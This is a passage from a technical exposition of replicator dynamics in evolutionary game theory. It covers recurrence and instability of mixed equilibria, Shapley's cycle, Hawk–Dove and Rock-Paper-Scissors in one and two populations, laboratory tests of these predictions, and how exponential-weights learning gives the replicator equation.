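To see why, let K be the set of states where S is at least c, for some c below its peak. In log-ratio coordinates K is bounded, so it has finite volume, and no path leaves it. Take a small region B inside K and a length of time T, and let W be the set of states in B that are outside B at every time T, 2T, 3T and so on. The flow carries W to a set at each of these times, and no two of these sets overlap. If the sets at times 2T and 5T shared a state, then running the flow backwards for 2T would show that some state from W was back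 in W at time 3T, when it should be outside B. These sets all have the same volume, and K has finite volume, so each must have volume zero. Almost every state in B therefore returns to B, and since T can be as long as we like, it returns infinitely often.

*From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* credits this application to earlier work on two-player and network zero-sum games. The theorem puts no limit on how long a path takes to return.

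Paths behave differently if a two-player game has no interior equilibrium. By a standard result on linear inequalities, one of the players then has two mixed strategies r and s such that r never earns less than s and earns more against at least one of the opponent's strategies. If this is player 1, the quantity

$$\sum_i (r_i - s_i)\ln x_i$$

rises at every interior state. A path can't keep returning to the neighbourhood of an interior state while this quantity rises, so every interior path approaches the boundary. This argument does not require the game to be zero-sum.

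In a zero-sum game, the strategies unused at a quasi-strict equilibrium disappear over time. At such an equilibrium (p, q), every unused strategy earns strictly less than those in use. Define S as before. It now rises at a rate equal to the sum of the unused strategies' shares, each multiplied by how much less that strategy earns at the equilibrium than those in use. S is bounded above, so its total rise is finite. Since shares also change at a limited speed, the unused strategies' shares must go to zero.

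### Time averages

Although paths in a zero-sum game do not converge to an interior equilibrium, their averages over time do if the equilibrium is unique. The argument needs only two players and a path that stays a fixed distance from the boundary. Start from the log-ratio equation for two strategies i and k of player 1,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_k} = (Ay)_i - (Ay)_k,$$

and average both sides from time 0 to time T. If $\bar y_T$ is the average of y over this period, then

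$$\frac{1}{T}\left[\ln\frac{x_i(T)}{x_k(T)} - \ln\frac{x_i(0)}{x_k(0)}\right] = (A\bar y_T)_i - (A\bar y_T)_k.$$

Because the path stays away from the boundary, the bracket is bounded and the left-hand side goes to zero. In the long run, all of player 1's strategies do equally well against population 2's average, and the same holds for player 2's strategies against population 1's average. For example, if every share stays between 10% and 80%, the bracket can't exceed about 4.2, so after 100 units of time the payoffs of any two of a player's strategies against the opponents' average differ by at most 0.042. Any limit of the averages is therefore an interior equilibrium, and if there is only one, the averages converge to it.

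Average payoffs also converge to their equilibrium values. The logarithm of $x_i$ changes at the rate $(Ay)_i - x\cdot Ay$ and stays bounded, so its rate of change averages to zero over time. Population 1's average payoff therefore approaches the payoff to strategy $i$ against $q$, which is the population's equilibrium payoff.

The derivation fails with three or more players because a player's payoff then depends on products of the other populations' shares, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

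### Best replies to the average

Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2007), in *Time Average Replicator and Best Reply Dynamics*, extend the analysis to paths that approach the boundary. Solving the last equation for the current shares gives

$$\frac{x_i(t)}{x_k(t)} = \frac{x_i(0)}{x_k(0)}\,\exp\bigl\{t\,\bigl[(A\bar y_t)_i - (A\bar y_t)_k\bigr]\bigr\}.$$

If strategy k would earn 0.1 less than strategy i against population 2's average state over the first 100 units of time, then the ratio of k's share to i's falls by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over that period. So population 1's current state is almost a best reply to population 2's average state so far, and the approximation improves with time.

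The average itself moves towards the current state, at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar x_t}{dt} = \frac{x(t) - \bar x_t}{t}.$$

Each population's average therefore moves towards an approximate best reply to the other's average, more and more slowly as t grows. The slowdown disappears if we measure time by ln t instead of t. The averages then approximately follow the best-response dynamics, a model in which a small fraction of each population keeps switching to a best reply to the other population's current state. Hofbauer and colleagues prove that the set of limits of the replicator averages is invariant under the best-response dynamics.

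In two-player zero-sum games, the best-response dynamics converge to the set of equilibria. The time averages of play under the replicator dynamics therefore also converge to this set, even if the game has no interior equilibrium. In two-player games generally, the averages do not always converge, but if they converge to a single state, that state is an equilibrium.

### Shapley's game

In 1964, Lloyd Shapley published the classic counterexample showing that fictitious play can fail to converge. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses a best reply to the opponent's average past play. *Fictitious play in 3x3 games* (Sparrow, van Strien and Harris, 2008) describes Shapley's game as one in which player 1 wants to copy player 2, and player 2 wants to be one step ahead of player 1. We can set the payoff at 1 for a player who succeeds and 0 for a player who doesn't.

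In the only equilibrium, both players use their three strategies equally often, and each earns 1/3. The eigenvalues there are

$$\pm\frac{1}{6} \pm \frac{i}{2\sqrt3},$$

so some deviations spiral outwards at a rate of 1/6.

If both populations use strategy 1, the second wants to move to strategy 2. Once it has done so, the first wants to follow, and so on through the pure profiles

$$(1,1)\to(1,2)\to(2,2)\to(2,3)\to(3,3)\to(3,1)\to(1,1).$$

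The six edges along this route form a heteroclinic cycle, a loop of rest points with a path from each to the next. A nearby interior path stays close to one profile for a while, then moves quickly to the next and stays near it for longer.

We can work out how much longer by following strategy 3 in population 2 after strategy 1 has displaced it. Near (3,1) and (1,2), it earns 1 less than the majority, so the logarithm of its share falls at a rate of about 1. Near (1,1), it earns the same as the majority. Near (2,2), it earns 1 more, but it has to make up everything it lost before it can take over. The stay near (2,2) therefore lasts about as long as those near (3,1) and (1,2) together. The same holds all the way round: if $T_k$ is the length of the k-th stay, then

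$$T_k \approx T_{k-1} + T_{k-3}.$$

Each stay ends up about 1.47 times as long as the one before, and each round takes about ten times as long as the previous one.

Since the latest stay always makes up about 32% of all the time elapsed, the averages can't settle, and the average share of each strategy swings between about 13% and 59%. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, proved that the averages approach the same polygon that the best-response dynamics follow in this game. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, many other dynamics also lead to Shapley's cycle.

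(With these payoffs, the cycle is not asymptotically stable as a set, because of ties such as the one near (1,1). If both players lose a little whenever neither succeeds, the ties disappear and the six edges form an attractor.)

Both players do better on the cycle than at the equilibrium, where each has an average payoff of 1/3. On the cycle, one player or the other succeeds at almost every moment, and each player's average payoff swings between about 0.41 and 0.59.

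### Slow escape with three strategies each

The equilibrium in Shapley's game is unstable because some of its eigenvalues have positive real parts. Hofbauer asked what happens if all the eigenvalues are purely imaginary but the game is not a rescaled zero-sum game. Such games are not rare. When each player has three strategies, the four eigenvalues are the positive and negative square roots of the two eigenvalues of a 2×2 matrix, which is the product of the two nonzero blocks of the log-ratio Jacobian. If the 2×2 matrix's eigenvalues are negative and different, they remain negative after any small enough change in payoffs, so the four eigenvalues stay purely imaginary.

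Near such an equilibrium, the linear approximation consists of two independent rotations at different speeds. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the squares of their sizes. Unless the two frequencies stand in certain simple ratios, the leading terms that the linear approximation drops make these sizes drift according to

$$\frac{d\rho_1}{dt} = \rho_1(a\rho_1 - 2b\rho_2), \qquad \frac{d\rho_2}{dt} = \rho_2(b\rho_2 - 2a\rho_1),$$

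where a and b depend on the payoffs. In rescaled zero-sum games, a and b are zero. Hofbauer computed them for general payoffs, in a calculation "for which you better reserve some quiet hours", and found that they are generically not zero.

The equilibrium is then unstable whatever the signs of a and b. If a is positive, the first rotation grows when the second is absent, and if b is positive, the second grows when the first is absent. If both are negative, each rotation shrinks when the other is absent, but both grow when aρ₁ = bρ₂. Hofbauer uses a theorem by Floris Takens to show that the full equations behave the same way.

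The escape is very slow. With a = 1 and only the first rotation present, a path that starts at distance 0.1 takes about 100 units of time to move well away, and one that starts at distance 0.01 takes about 10,000. Hofbauer describes this waiting time as inversely proportional to the distance, but his equations make it inversely proportional to the square of the distance. At the saddle of the coordination game, by contrast, starting ten times closer adds only about 3.5 units. Someone running a simulation or experiment could therefore easily mistake an equilibrium with such a slow escape for a stable one.

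Paths that escape may or may not go to the boundary. When a or b is close to zero, Hofbauer expects many paths, some of them chaotic, to stay in a bounded region around the unstable equilibrium and keep returning to where they started. He also expects generic instability to hold with more than three strategies, but did not prove it.

### An open conjecture

Rescaled zero-sum games are the only two-player games in which anyone has proved an isolated interior equilibrium to be Lyapunov stable. Hofbauer and Sigmund conjecture that no other two-player games have such an equilibrium. They state the conjecture in terms of Nash–Pareto pairs. An equilibrium is a Nash–Pareto pair if, whenever both players have deviated from it and one would lose by returning alone to their equilibrium strategy, the other would gain by returning alone to theirs. An interior equilibrium has this property exactly when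 the game is a rescaled zero-sum game.

The conjecture is true when both players have two strategies, because every game with a centre is then a rescaled zero-sum game. Hofbauer's result supports it when each player has three strategies, but leaves open the exceptional games in which a or b is zero. Nobody appears to have published a proof or a counterexample. Hofbauer made a similar conjecture about the best-response dynamics, and *Piecewise Linear Hamiltonian Flows Associated to Zero-Sum Games* (2010) lists it as open.

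The closest recent result requires a stronger kind of stability. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) considers a large family of learning rules, including the replicator equation, under which each player moves in some direction that raises their own payoff. It calls an equilibrium uniformly stable if its eigenvalues are purely imaginary under every rule in the family. It proves, for any number of players, that if all states near a mixed equilibrium meet the same condition, no small joint deviation benefits all players, in the sense of the comparison above.

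With two players, uniform stability of an isolated interior equilibrium implies that the game is a rescaled zero-sum game. Some rules in the family almost confine each population to a single direction of change, so each player effectively has two strategies. Uniform stability rules out saddles in all these reduced games, which is possible only if the terms through which the players affect each other's incentives are proportional, with opposite signs. Proving the conjecture would require deriving the same conclusion from stability under the replicator equation alone.

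### Chaos in Rock-Paper-Scissors

Two populations playing Rock-Paper-Scissors with unequal payoffs for ties show how special the zero-sum case is. In the earlier version of this game, both players earned the same for a tie. If a tie instead earns ε₁ for player 1 and ε₂ for player 2, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium with equal shares satisfy

$$\lambda^2 = \frac{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2 - 3 \pm i\sqrt3\,(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)}{9}.$$

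They are purely imaginary only if ε₁ + ε₂ = 0, which makes the game zero-sum. Otherwise some deviations grow, as the conjecture requires.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated this game as a model of two individuals who learn by reinforcement. They made it zero-sum by setting the players' payoffs for a tie to ε₁ = ε and ε₂ = −ε. When ε = 0, the paths wind regularly around doughnut-shaped surfaces. When ε is 0.25 or 0.5, some paths remain regular, but others become chaotic, and tiny differences between their starting states grow exponentially.

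Whether a path is regular or chaotic can depend on a few percentage points in the starting state. At ε = 0.5, Sato and colleagues started the second player at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, and the first at 50% rock with varying amounts of paper. With 1% paper, the distance between neighbouring paths grows at an average rate of about 0.06, so it doubles roughly every 11 units of time. With 4% paper, the rate is 0.012, and with 5% the path is regular. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that you can't tell from an arbitrary starting state which kind will follow.

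Even when play is chaotic, S remains constant and volume is preserved, so almost every path returns close to its start and the averages still converge to the equilibrium. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* notes that the players therefore lose nothing on average by failing to settle. But their payoffs fluctuate, so a risk-averse player would prefer the equilibrium, as Sato and colleagues point out.

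If the tie payoffs don't cancel, S is no longer constant. It changes at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = (\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)\left(\tfrac13 - m\right),$$

where m is the current probability of a tie. With ε₁ = −0.1 and ε₂ = 0.05, the simulated path approaches a heteroclinic cycle on the boundary, and each player moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The stays near each pure strategy lengthen linearly, and not by a constant factor as in Shapley's game. With the signs reversed, the path also approaches the boundary and the stays again lengthen linearly on average, but their lengths vary chaotically.

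## One population instead of two

The instability theorem assumes a separate population for each player role, but some games have no distinct roles. When two animals of the same species meet over food, both have the same options, and members of a single population play each other. A strategy's payoff can then fall as the strategy spreads, and this feedback allows a mixed state to attract nearby states.

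### How volume changes in a single population

Let $a_{hk}$ be the payoff to strategy h against strategy k, so that $(Ax)_h$ is h's payoff against a randomly chosen member of the population. With strategy 0 as the reference, the log-ratios $z_h = \ln(x_h/x_0)$ follow

$$\frac{dz_h}{dt} = (Ax)_h - (Ax)_0.$$

The average payoff cancels, just as it does with separate populations, but the right-hand side still depends on $z_h$. A small increase in $z_h$ raises the share of h and lowers all other shares in proportion. This changes the payoff of any strategy i at the rate $x_h[a_{ih} - (Ax)_i]$, and so

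$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_h}\left(\frac{dz_h}{dt}\right) = x_h\bigl[a_{hh} - (Ax)_h\bigr] - x_h\bigl[a_{0h} - (Ax)_0\bigr].$$

The divergence is the sum of these terms over all strategies except the reference. For h = 0 the expression is zero, so we can include it in the sum. The second parts then add up to $(Ax)_0 - (Ax)_0 = 0$, which leaves

$$\text{divergence} = \sum_h x_h a_{hh} - x\cdot Ax.$$

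This is the average payoff if everybody met their own type, minus the average payoff when people meet at random. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that adding the same number to every payoff in a column of A leaves the replicator equation unchanged. The divergence should therefore stay the same, and it does, because both terms change by the same amount.

We can also write the divergence as a sum over pairs of different strategies:

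$$\sum_{h<k} x_h x_k\,\bigl(a_{hh} + a_{kk} - a_{hk} - a_{kh}\bigr).$$

If every pair of strategies earns more in total when each meets itself than when they meet each other, volume expands everywhere, so the earlier volume argument still applies and no closed set in the interior attracts. For example, in the coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1, the divergence is 3x(1−x) and the mixed equilibrium at one third repels. If strategies earn more in total when they meet each other, volume shrinks and the argument fails.

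### Hawk–Dove

Suppose two animals compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk fights for it, and a Dove gives way to a Hawk. Two Doves share the resource, while two Hawks fight until one is injured, which lowers its payoff by C. With V = 2 and C = 4, an animal's average payoffs are as follows.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

If x is the share of Hawks, a Hawk earns 2 − 3x and a Dove earns 1 − x. The replicator equation is therefore

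$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(1-2x).$$

Hawks increase when they make up less than half of the population and decrease when they make up more than half. Every path that starts with both hawks and doves converges to the mixed equilibrium at one half. The divergence is −2x(1−x), which equals −½ at the equilibrium, and small deviations shrink at rate ½.

Now let two separate populations play the same game, with Hawk shares x and y:

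$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(1-2y), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(1-2x).$$

At x = y = ½ the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1/2 \\ -1/2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues −½ and ½. If both populations have slightly too many Hawks, the excess shrinks, as it does in a single population. But if one has slightly too many and the other slightly too few, the gap between them grows. Hawks do well against a population with few Hawks, so they spread further in the population that already has more of them.

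Suppose the two populations start with 51% and 49% Hawks. After about 8.4 units of time, the shares are 90% and 10%, and eventually one population is all Hawks and the other all Doves. In a single population, the share of Hawks takes the same time to fall from 90% to 51%.

The single-population equation describes the diagonal of the two-population square, where x = y. This diagonal is the curve that leads into the saddle. A single population's state cannot leave the diagonal, so the mixed equilibrium is attracting.

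### Rock-Paper-Scissors

With three strategies, we can see volume shrink or expand around a cycle. Let a win earn w, a loss cost l and a tie earn 0, where w and l are positive. With the strategies in the order rock, paper, scissors, the payoff matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -l & w \\ w & 0 & -l \\ -l & w & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The only equilibrium is the centre, where each strategy has a share of one third. The sum of the pairwise products of the shares is $Q = x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_1$. The average payoff is $(w-l)Q$ and ties earn nothing, so the divergence is $-(w-l)Q$. Throughout the interior, volume shrinks if $w > l$ and expands if $w < l$.

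The product of the three shares shows where the paths go. Its logarithm changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(x_1x_2x_3) = (w-l)(1-3Q).$$

The factor 1 − 3Q is zero at the centre and positive everywhere else. If w > l, the product rises towards its maximum, and every interior path spirals in to the centre. If l > w, the product falls towards zero, and every interior path except the one resting at the centre spirals out to the edges of the triangle. If w = l, the product is constant along each path, and the paths are closed curves.

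The eigenvalues at the centre are

$$\frac{l-w}{6} \pm i\,\frac{w+l}{2\sqrt3}.$$

For w = 2 and l = 1, each small loop around the equilibrium is about 30% of the size of the previous one. With two separate populations, the equilibrium is unstable whenever w and l differ, as in the earlier version where ties had a payoff.

The wins and losses need not be the same for every pair of strategies. Hofbauer and Sigmund credit Christopher Zeeman (1980) with showing that the interior equilibrium of any such game attracts all interior paths exactly when the product of the three win payoffs exceeds the product of the three losses. An equivalent condition is that the average payoff at the equilibrium is positive when ties earn 0, which by the formula above means that the divergence there is negative.

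With more strategies, an interior equilibrium can be unstable even when volume shrinks. Suppose five strategies form a ring, and each earns 1 against the strategy before it and 0 otherwise. The divergence is −x·Ax, which is negative throughout the interior. But at the equilibrium with equal shares, one pair of eigenvalues has a real part of about 0.06 and the other about −0.16, so some deviations spiral outwards.

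A theorem in Hofbauer and Sigmund shows that this game is permanent, so every interior path ends up in one compact set away from the boundary. The game has no other interior equilibrium, and the set of starting states that lead to this one has zero volume, so almost every path keeps moving inside the simplex forever. With three strategies, a single population can't have an isolated cycle, but with four there are examples of attracting cycles, and simulations show chaotic attractors.

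### Why an interior ESS attracts every path

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) p must meet two conditions for every other strategy q. First, q must not earn more against p than p earns against itself. Second, if q earns the same against p as p does, then p must earn more against q than q earns against itself.

Hawk–Dove shows why the second condition matters. In a population where everyone plays Hawk half of the time, a mutant that always plays Hawk earns ½ against a resident, the same as another resident would. But against another such mutant it earns −1, while a resident facing that mutant earns −½. As the mutants become more common, they therefore earn less than the residents.

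At an interior equilibrium p, all strategies earn the same against p, so the first condition always holds with equality. An interior ESS must therefore satisfy

$$p\cdot Aq > q\cdot Aq \qquad \text{for every } q \neq p.$$

Now define

$$L = \sum_h p_h \ln x_h.$$

The same calculation as for zero-sum games gives

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = p\cdot Ax - x\cdot Ax,$$

which is positive at every interior state except p. A function like L, which rises along every path until the path reaches a rest point, is a Lyapunov function. L has its only peak at p and falls to minus infinity at the boundary. A path can't reach states where L is lower than at its start. Among the remaining states, those outside a given neighbourhood of p all have L rising at a rate above some positive minimum, so the path must eventually enter the neighbourhood. Hence every interior path converges to p. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with w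 > l, the centre is an ESS, and L is one third of the logarithm of the product of the shares.

With two populations, we can add up the corresponding sums for both, but the total need not rise. Let ξ and η be the two populations' deviations from p. The total changes at the rate

$$-\,\xi\cdot A\eta - \eta\cdot A\xi,$$

and reversing the deviation in one population reverses the sign. In a single population, the rate is −ξ·Aξ, which stays the same if we reverse ξ. In Hawk–Dove, for example, let ξ and η be just the deviations in the Hawk shares. The rate is then 2ξ² for one population and 4ξη for two, which is negative if one has too many Hawks and the other too few.

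### When players can see their roles

The mixed ESS of Hawk–Dove is consistent with Selten's theorem about opponents with different roles, because the animals in that model have no roles to base their choice on.

Suppose instead that every contest is between a territory's owner and an intruder, that both animals know which is which, and that each animal is the owner half the time. Residents ignore the roles and play Hawk with probability one half. Consider a mutant that plays Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder. Against residents it earns ½ in either role, the same as a resident. Against another mutant it earns 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, an average of 1. A resident that meets the mutant earns 1.5 as owner and −0.5 as intruder, an average of ½. The mutants therefore do better than the residents once they begin to meet each other, and the old mixed strategy is no longer an ESS.

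The important difference between the two kinds of model is therefore whether players can condition their behaviour on their role. As Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021) explain in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, they can with two populations but not with one.

In an intermediate case, individuals have roles but also meet others in the same role. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reviews how theorists have defined an ESS for two roles. When opponents always have different roles, an ESS must be pure if the definition requires residents to do better than mutants in both roles or in total across them. Ross Cressman's weaker definition requires residents to do better in at least one role, and it allows a mixed ESS if individuals also play against their own role. If they don't, a mutant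 that appears in only one role can still tie with the residents at a mixed equilibrium, as in Selten's argument.

### Hawk–Dove in the laboratory

The theory predicts that changing only who meets whom, with the payoffs fixed, will change which equilibrium people reach. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) tested this in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, with payoffs of 0 for two Hawks, 9 each for two Doves, and 15 for the Hawk and 3 for the Dove when the two meet. The mixed equilibrium has two thirds Hawks and gives an average payoff of 5, while the pure equilibria give 15 to one side and 3 to the other.

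They ran eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Each session had 20 periods of two minutes, in which subjects could switch between the strategies at any time. A subject earned the average payoff against all possible opponents, who were all the other subjects in half of the periods and only the members of the other group in the rest. The instructions described both arrangements, but the experimenters didn't tell subjects which one was in force. The computer assigned starting strategies at random.

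| At the end of a period | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Hawks, predicted | 67% | 50% |
| Share of Hawks, estimated | 69% | 58% |
| Gap between the groups, predicted | 21 points | 100 points |
| Gap between the groups, estimated | 23 points | 60 points |
| Total payoff as a share of the maximum, predicted | 56% | 100% |
| Total payoff as a share of the maximum, estimated | 55% | 77% |

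Chance alone should produce the 21-point gap in the first column when 12 people each play Hawk with probability two thirds and we compare the more aggressive half with the other half. Play matched the one-population predictions within seconds. With two populations, the groups moved apart as predicted but had not separated completely after two minutes. On average, one member of the Hawk group and between one and two members of the Dove group still deviated.

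The starting strategies influenced, but didn't fully determine, which group became the Hawks. In 39 of the two-population periods, the random start put one group above the equilibrium share of Hawks and the other below it. The theory predicts that the group above will become the Hawks. This prediction held in 17 of 19 cases when that was the same group as in the previous period, but in only 11 of 20 when it was the other group. Another departure from the theory was an early surge of Hawk play in both groups, strongest in later periods. Oprea and colleagues suggest that the groups fought short vendettas before settling down.

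Their data also suggest that few subjects randomised. Most specialised in one strategy, so the mixture existed mainly in the population as a whole. In the one-population periods, only about 60% of subjects used the better strategy at any moment, but the two strategies earned nearly the same, so the others lost little.

An earlier experiment by Daniel Friedman, published in 1996, may have been too short to show the separation. Groups played for only 10 to 16 rounds, with everyone choosing at the same time, and populations that start out alike leave a saddle slowly. In the two-population games, play stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81% of cases and came within one player of the predicted pure equilibrium in only 14%.

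### Between one population and two

Animals that compete with another species usually also compete with their own, and traders may bargain both with neighbours and with visitors. We can model this by giving encounters with the other population a weight κ and encounters within one's own population a weight 1 − κ. For Hawk–Dove with V = 2 and C = 4, the equation for the first population becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,\bigl[1 - 2(1-\kappa)x - 2\kappa y\bigr],$$

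and the equation for y is the same with x and y exchanged. At the mixed equilibrium the eigenvalues are −½ and κ − ½. If both populations deviate in the same direction, the deviation always shrinks. If they deviate in opposite directions, it shrinks only if κ is below one half, which means that individuals meet their own population more often than the other.

The eigenvalues add up to κ − 1, so volume near the equilibrium shrinks for every κ below 1. But the equilibrium is still a saddle when κ is between one half and 1. A small amount of contact within each population therefore invalidates the volume argument without making the mixed equilibrium attracting.

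Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, tested this model with the payoffs that Oprea and colleagues used. With these payoffs, the mixed equilibrium is again attracting when κ is below one half, and the populations should separate completely when κ exceeds two thirds. Between these values, one population should consist only of Hawks while the other remains mixed. At κ = 0.6, the predicted shares of Hawks are 100% and 17%.

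Each of six sessions had two populations of 12 subjects, who played for 210 seconds at each of six values of κ. In the last minute, the two populations' Hawk shares differed by the following amounts:

| κ | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in three sessions, about 0.15 in the others |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions, 0.45 in the other |
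| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

The transition occurs roughly where the theory predicts, but at κ = 0.6 the populations separated much less than predicted. One reason may be that they needed more time. According to the eigenvalues, differences between the populations grow only a fifth as fast at κ = 0.6 as at κ = 1, so groups that start out alike would stay alike for longer.

Other departures are harder to explain by slow adjustment. Where the mixed equilibrium should attract play, subjects chose Hawk less often than predicted. With two fully separate populations, almost everyone in the Hawk groups played Hawk, but so did up to nearly 20% of the Dove groups. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that some members of a Dove group gave up a little payoff, hoping to push play towards the equilibrium that favoured their side. In some sessions at κ = 0.8, the two groups exchanged roles several times.

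A larger experiment by Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) covered 48 variants of coupled games with two strategies, and the results again largely agreed with the theory. Play settled farther from the predicted state when that state's eigenvalues were small, meaning that it attracts only weakly.

### Rock-Paper-Scissors in the laboratory

*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) compares games that share an equilibrium but differ in whether it is stable. In all of them, the equilibrium is 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors, and everyone earns 48 there. A tie pays 36 in the stable game and 60 in the unstable one.

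These two numbers determine the divergence at the equilibrium, which is 36 − 48 = −12 in the stable game and 60 − 48 = 12 in the unstable one. The eigenvalues are −6 ± 9√3i and 6 ± 9√3i. Under the replicator equation, each small loop in the stable game should therefore be about 9% of the size of the previous loop, and each small loop in the unstable game about 11 times the size of the previous loop.

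Eleven groups of eight students each played 25 three-minute periods, with each group forming a single population. A coloured triangle on the screen showed the current payoff of every mixture, and subjects clicked on the mixture they wanted. In the slow version, a subject's mixture moved towards the clicked point, taking 10 seconds to go from one corner to another. In a faster version it changed at once, and in two further versions everyone chose simultaneously every nine seconds.

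The unstable game produced clear cycles in the predicted direction. When the experimenters reversed which strategy beats which, the cycles also reversed. In every version, play stayed further from equilibrium in the unstable game than in the stable one.

The cycles in the stable game did not die out, contrary to the theory. In one slow period, the population went round the equilibrium about a dozen times. The cycles usually shrank from one period to the next, but even in later periods the population remained about 0.1 from the equilibrium, measured as straight-line distance between the shares. In the unstable game, the replicator equation predicts cycles that approach the boundary, but the observed cycles were considerably smaller.

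Cason and colleagues think that a noisy version of the best-response dynamics fits better. After collecting the data, they also suggested that the cycles persist because people change their strategies in large steps and overshoot, so the population can keep circling an equilibrium that would attract it under gradual adjustment. In simulations of this process, the cycles were still larger in the unstable game.

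The evidence is less clear when players choose simultaneously. Cason and colleagues found no significant cycles in the stable game under these conditions. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects what it calls two mathematical mistakes in their method of counting cycles, and reports significant cycles in all the versions with simultaneous choices.

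An experiment by Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy, summarised by Cason and colleagues, is closer to the game with w and l. A loss always cost 1, while a win earned 0.1, 1 or 3. In 30 sessions, groups of eight played 100 rounds, choosing simultaneously. Play was further from the equilibrium than random sampling would explain only when a win earned 0.1, the unstable case. Hoffman and colleagues reported no cycles. The replicator equation predicts closed curves when a win earns 1, but the distance from equilibrium was about as small then as when a win earned 3.

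### Matching Pennies and more recent experiments

*Essays on Bimatrix Games in the Laboratory* (Zhao, 2021) reports the closest test for separate populations. In one version of Matching Pennies, player 1 earns 800 if both players choose their first strategy and 200 if both choose their second, while player 2 earns 200 if their choices differ. In the only equilibrium, player 1 uses each strategy half the time and player 2 uses the first strategy 20% of the time. Under the replicator equation, play should circle this point, and its average over time should match it.

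Across eight sessions, which varied the matching, the timing and whether subjects could choose explicit mixtures, the equilibrium often predicted average play poorly. In many treatments, a 50–50 mix by both players predicted it better. The equilibrium was more accurate when subjects played against the average of the other population than when they met one opponent at a time. In a comparison game whose only equilibrium was pure, that equilibrium was the best predictor.

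The 50–50 averages are consistent with cycling. If two players can use only pure strategies and one of them switches at regular intervals, play moves around the four corners of the square and spends equal time at each. Under the replicator equation, play stays longer at some corners than at others, which is why its averages match the equilibrium.

Stability also mattered in a pricing experiment reported in *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2020). In the market it studied, the only equilibrium has sellers charging a range of prices. The distribution of prices was close to this equilibrium under parameters that should make it stable, but prices were higher than the equilibrium predicts under parameters that should make it unstable.

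In *Human game experiment to verify the equilibrium selection controlled by design*, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2024) tried to steer people towards a particular equilibrium by altering a game's dynamics with control theory. The long-run distribution of strategies, the cycles and the speed of convergence were all consistent with evolutionary game theory.

Many of these experiments made it unusually easy for subjects to find better strategies. Arigapudi and colleagues point out that both Hawk–Dove experiments showed subjects the exact payoff of each action against the current population. Even so, in an attacker–defender experiment by Daniel Stephenson (2019) that also displayed exact payoffs, 10–20% of subjects switched from better strategies to worse ones. Arigapudi and colleagues propose a Hawk–Dove experiment in which each subject sees only what their own opponent does. If the gain from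 playing Hawk against a Dove is large enough, they expect two separate populations to remain mixed.

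## Why mixed equilibria are hard to learn

The replicator equation also applies when each role has a single player instead of a population. For example, two people might play the same game repeatedly and gradually adjust their probabilities. The numbers $x_{ih}$ are then one player's mixed strategy again, and the instability theorem applies to how the players learn.

### From cumulative payoffs to the replicator equation

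Suppose each player keeps a running total of what every pure strategy would have earned so far against the others' mixed strategies. If $y_{ih}$ is the total for player i's strategy h, then

$$\frac{dy_{ih}}{dt} = u_i(h, x_{-i}).$$

The player uses each strategy with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total:

$$x_{ih} = \frac{e^{y_{ih}}}{\sum_k e^{y_{ik}}}.$$

Computer scientists call this rule exponential weights. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

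$$\frac{1}{x_{ih}}\frac{dx_{ih}}{dt} = u_i(h,x_{-i}) - \sum_k x_{ik}\,u_i(k,x_{-i}) = u_i(h,x_{-i}) - u_i(x),$$

which is the replicator equation. The log-ratios from the volume argument now have a simple meaning: they are differences between the cumulative payoffs of two strategies.

Other routes lead to the same equation. Weibull's dissatisfied imitators are one, and Bruegger (2005), in *Replicator Dynamics with Frequency Dependent Stage Games*, lists several more, including a model of reinforcement learning that Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin published in 1997. A reinforcement learner needs no running totals. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and that a player who has just earned u moves a small fraction θu of the way towards always playing the strategy that earned it. The probability $x_h$ then rises by $\theta u(1-x_h)$ if the player used h and falls by $\theta u x_h$ otherwise.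 With $u_h$ as the expected payoff to h, the average change is

$$x_h\,\theta u_h(1-x_h) - \sum_{k\ne h} x_k\,\theta u_k x_h = \theta\,x_h\Bigl(u_h - \sum_k x_k u_k\Bigr).$$

If θ is small, many small changes average out and play stays close to a path of the replicator equation for a long time, though not necessarily forever.

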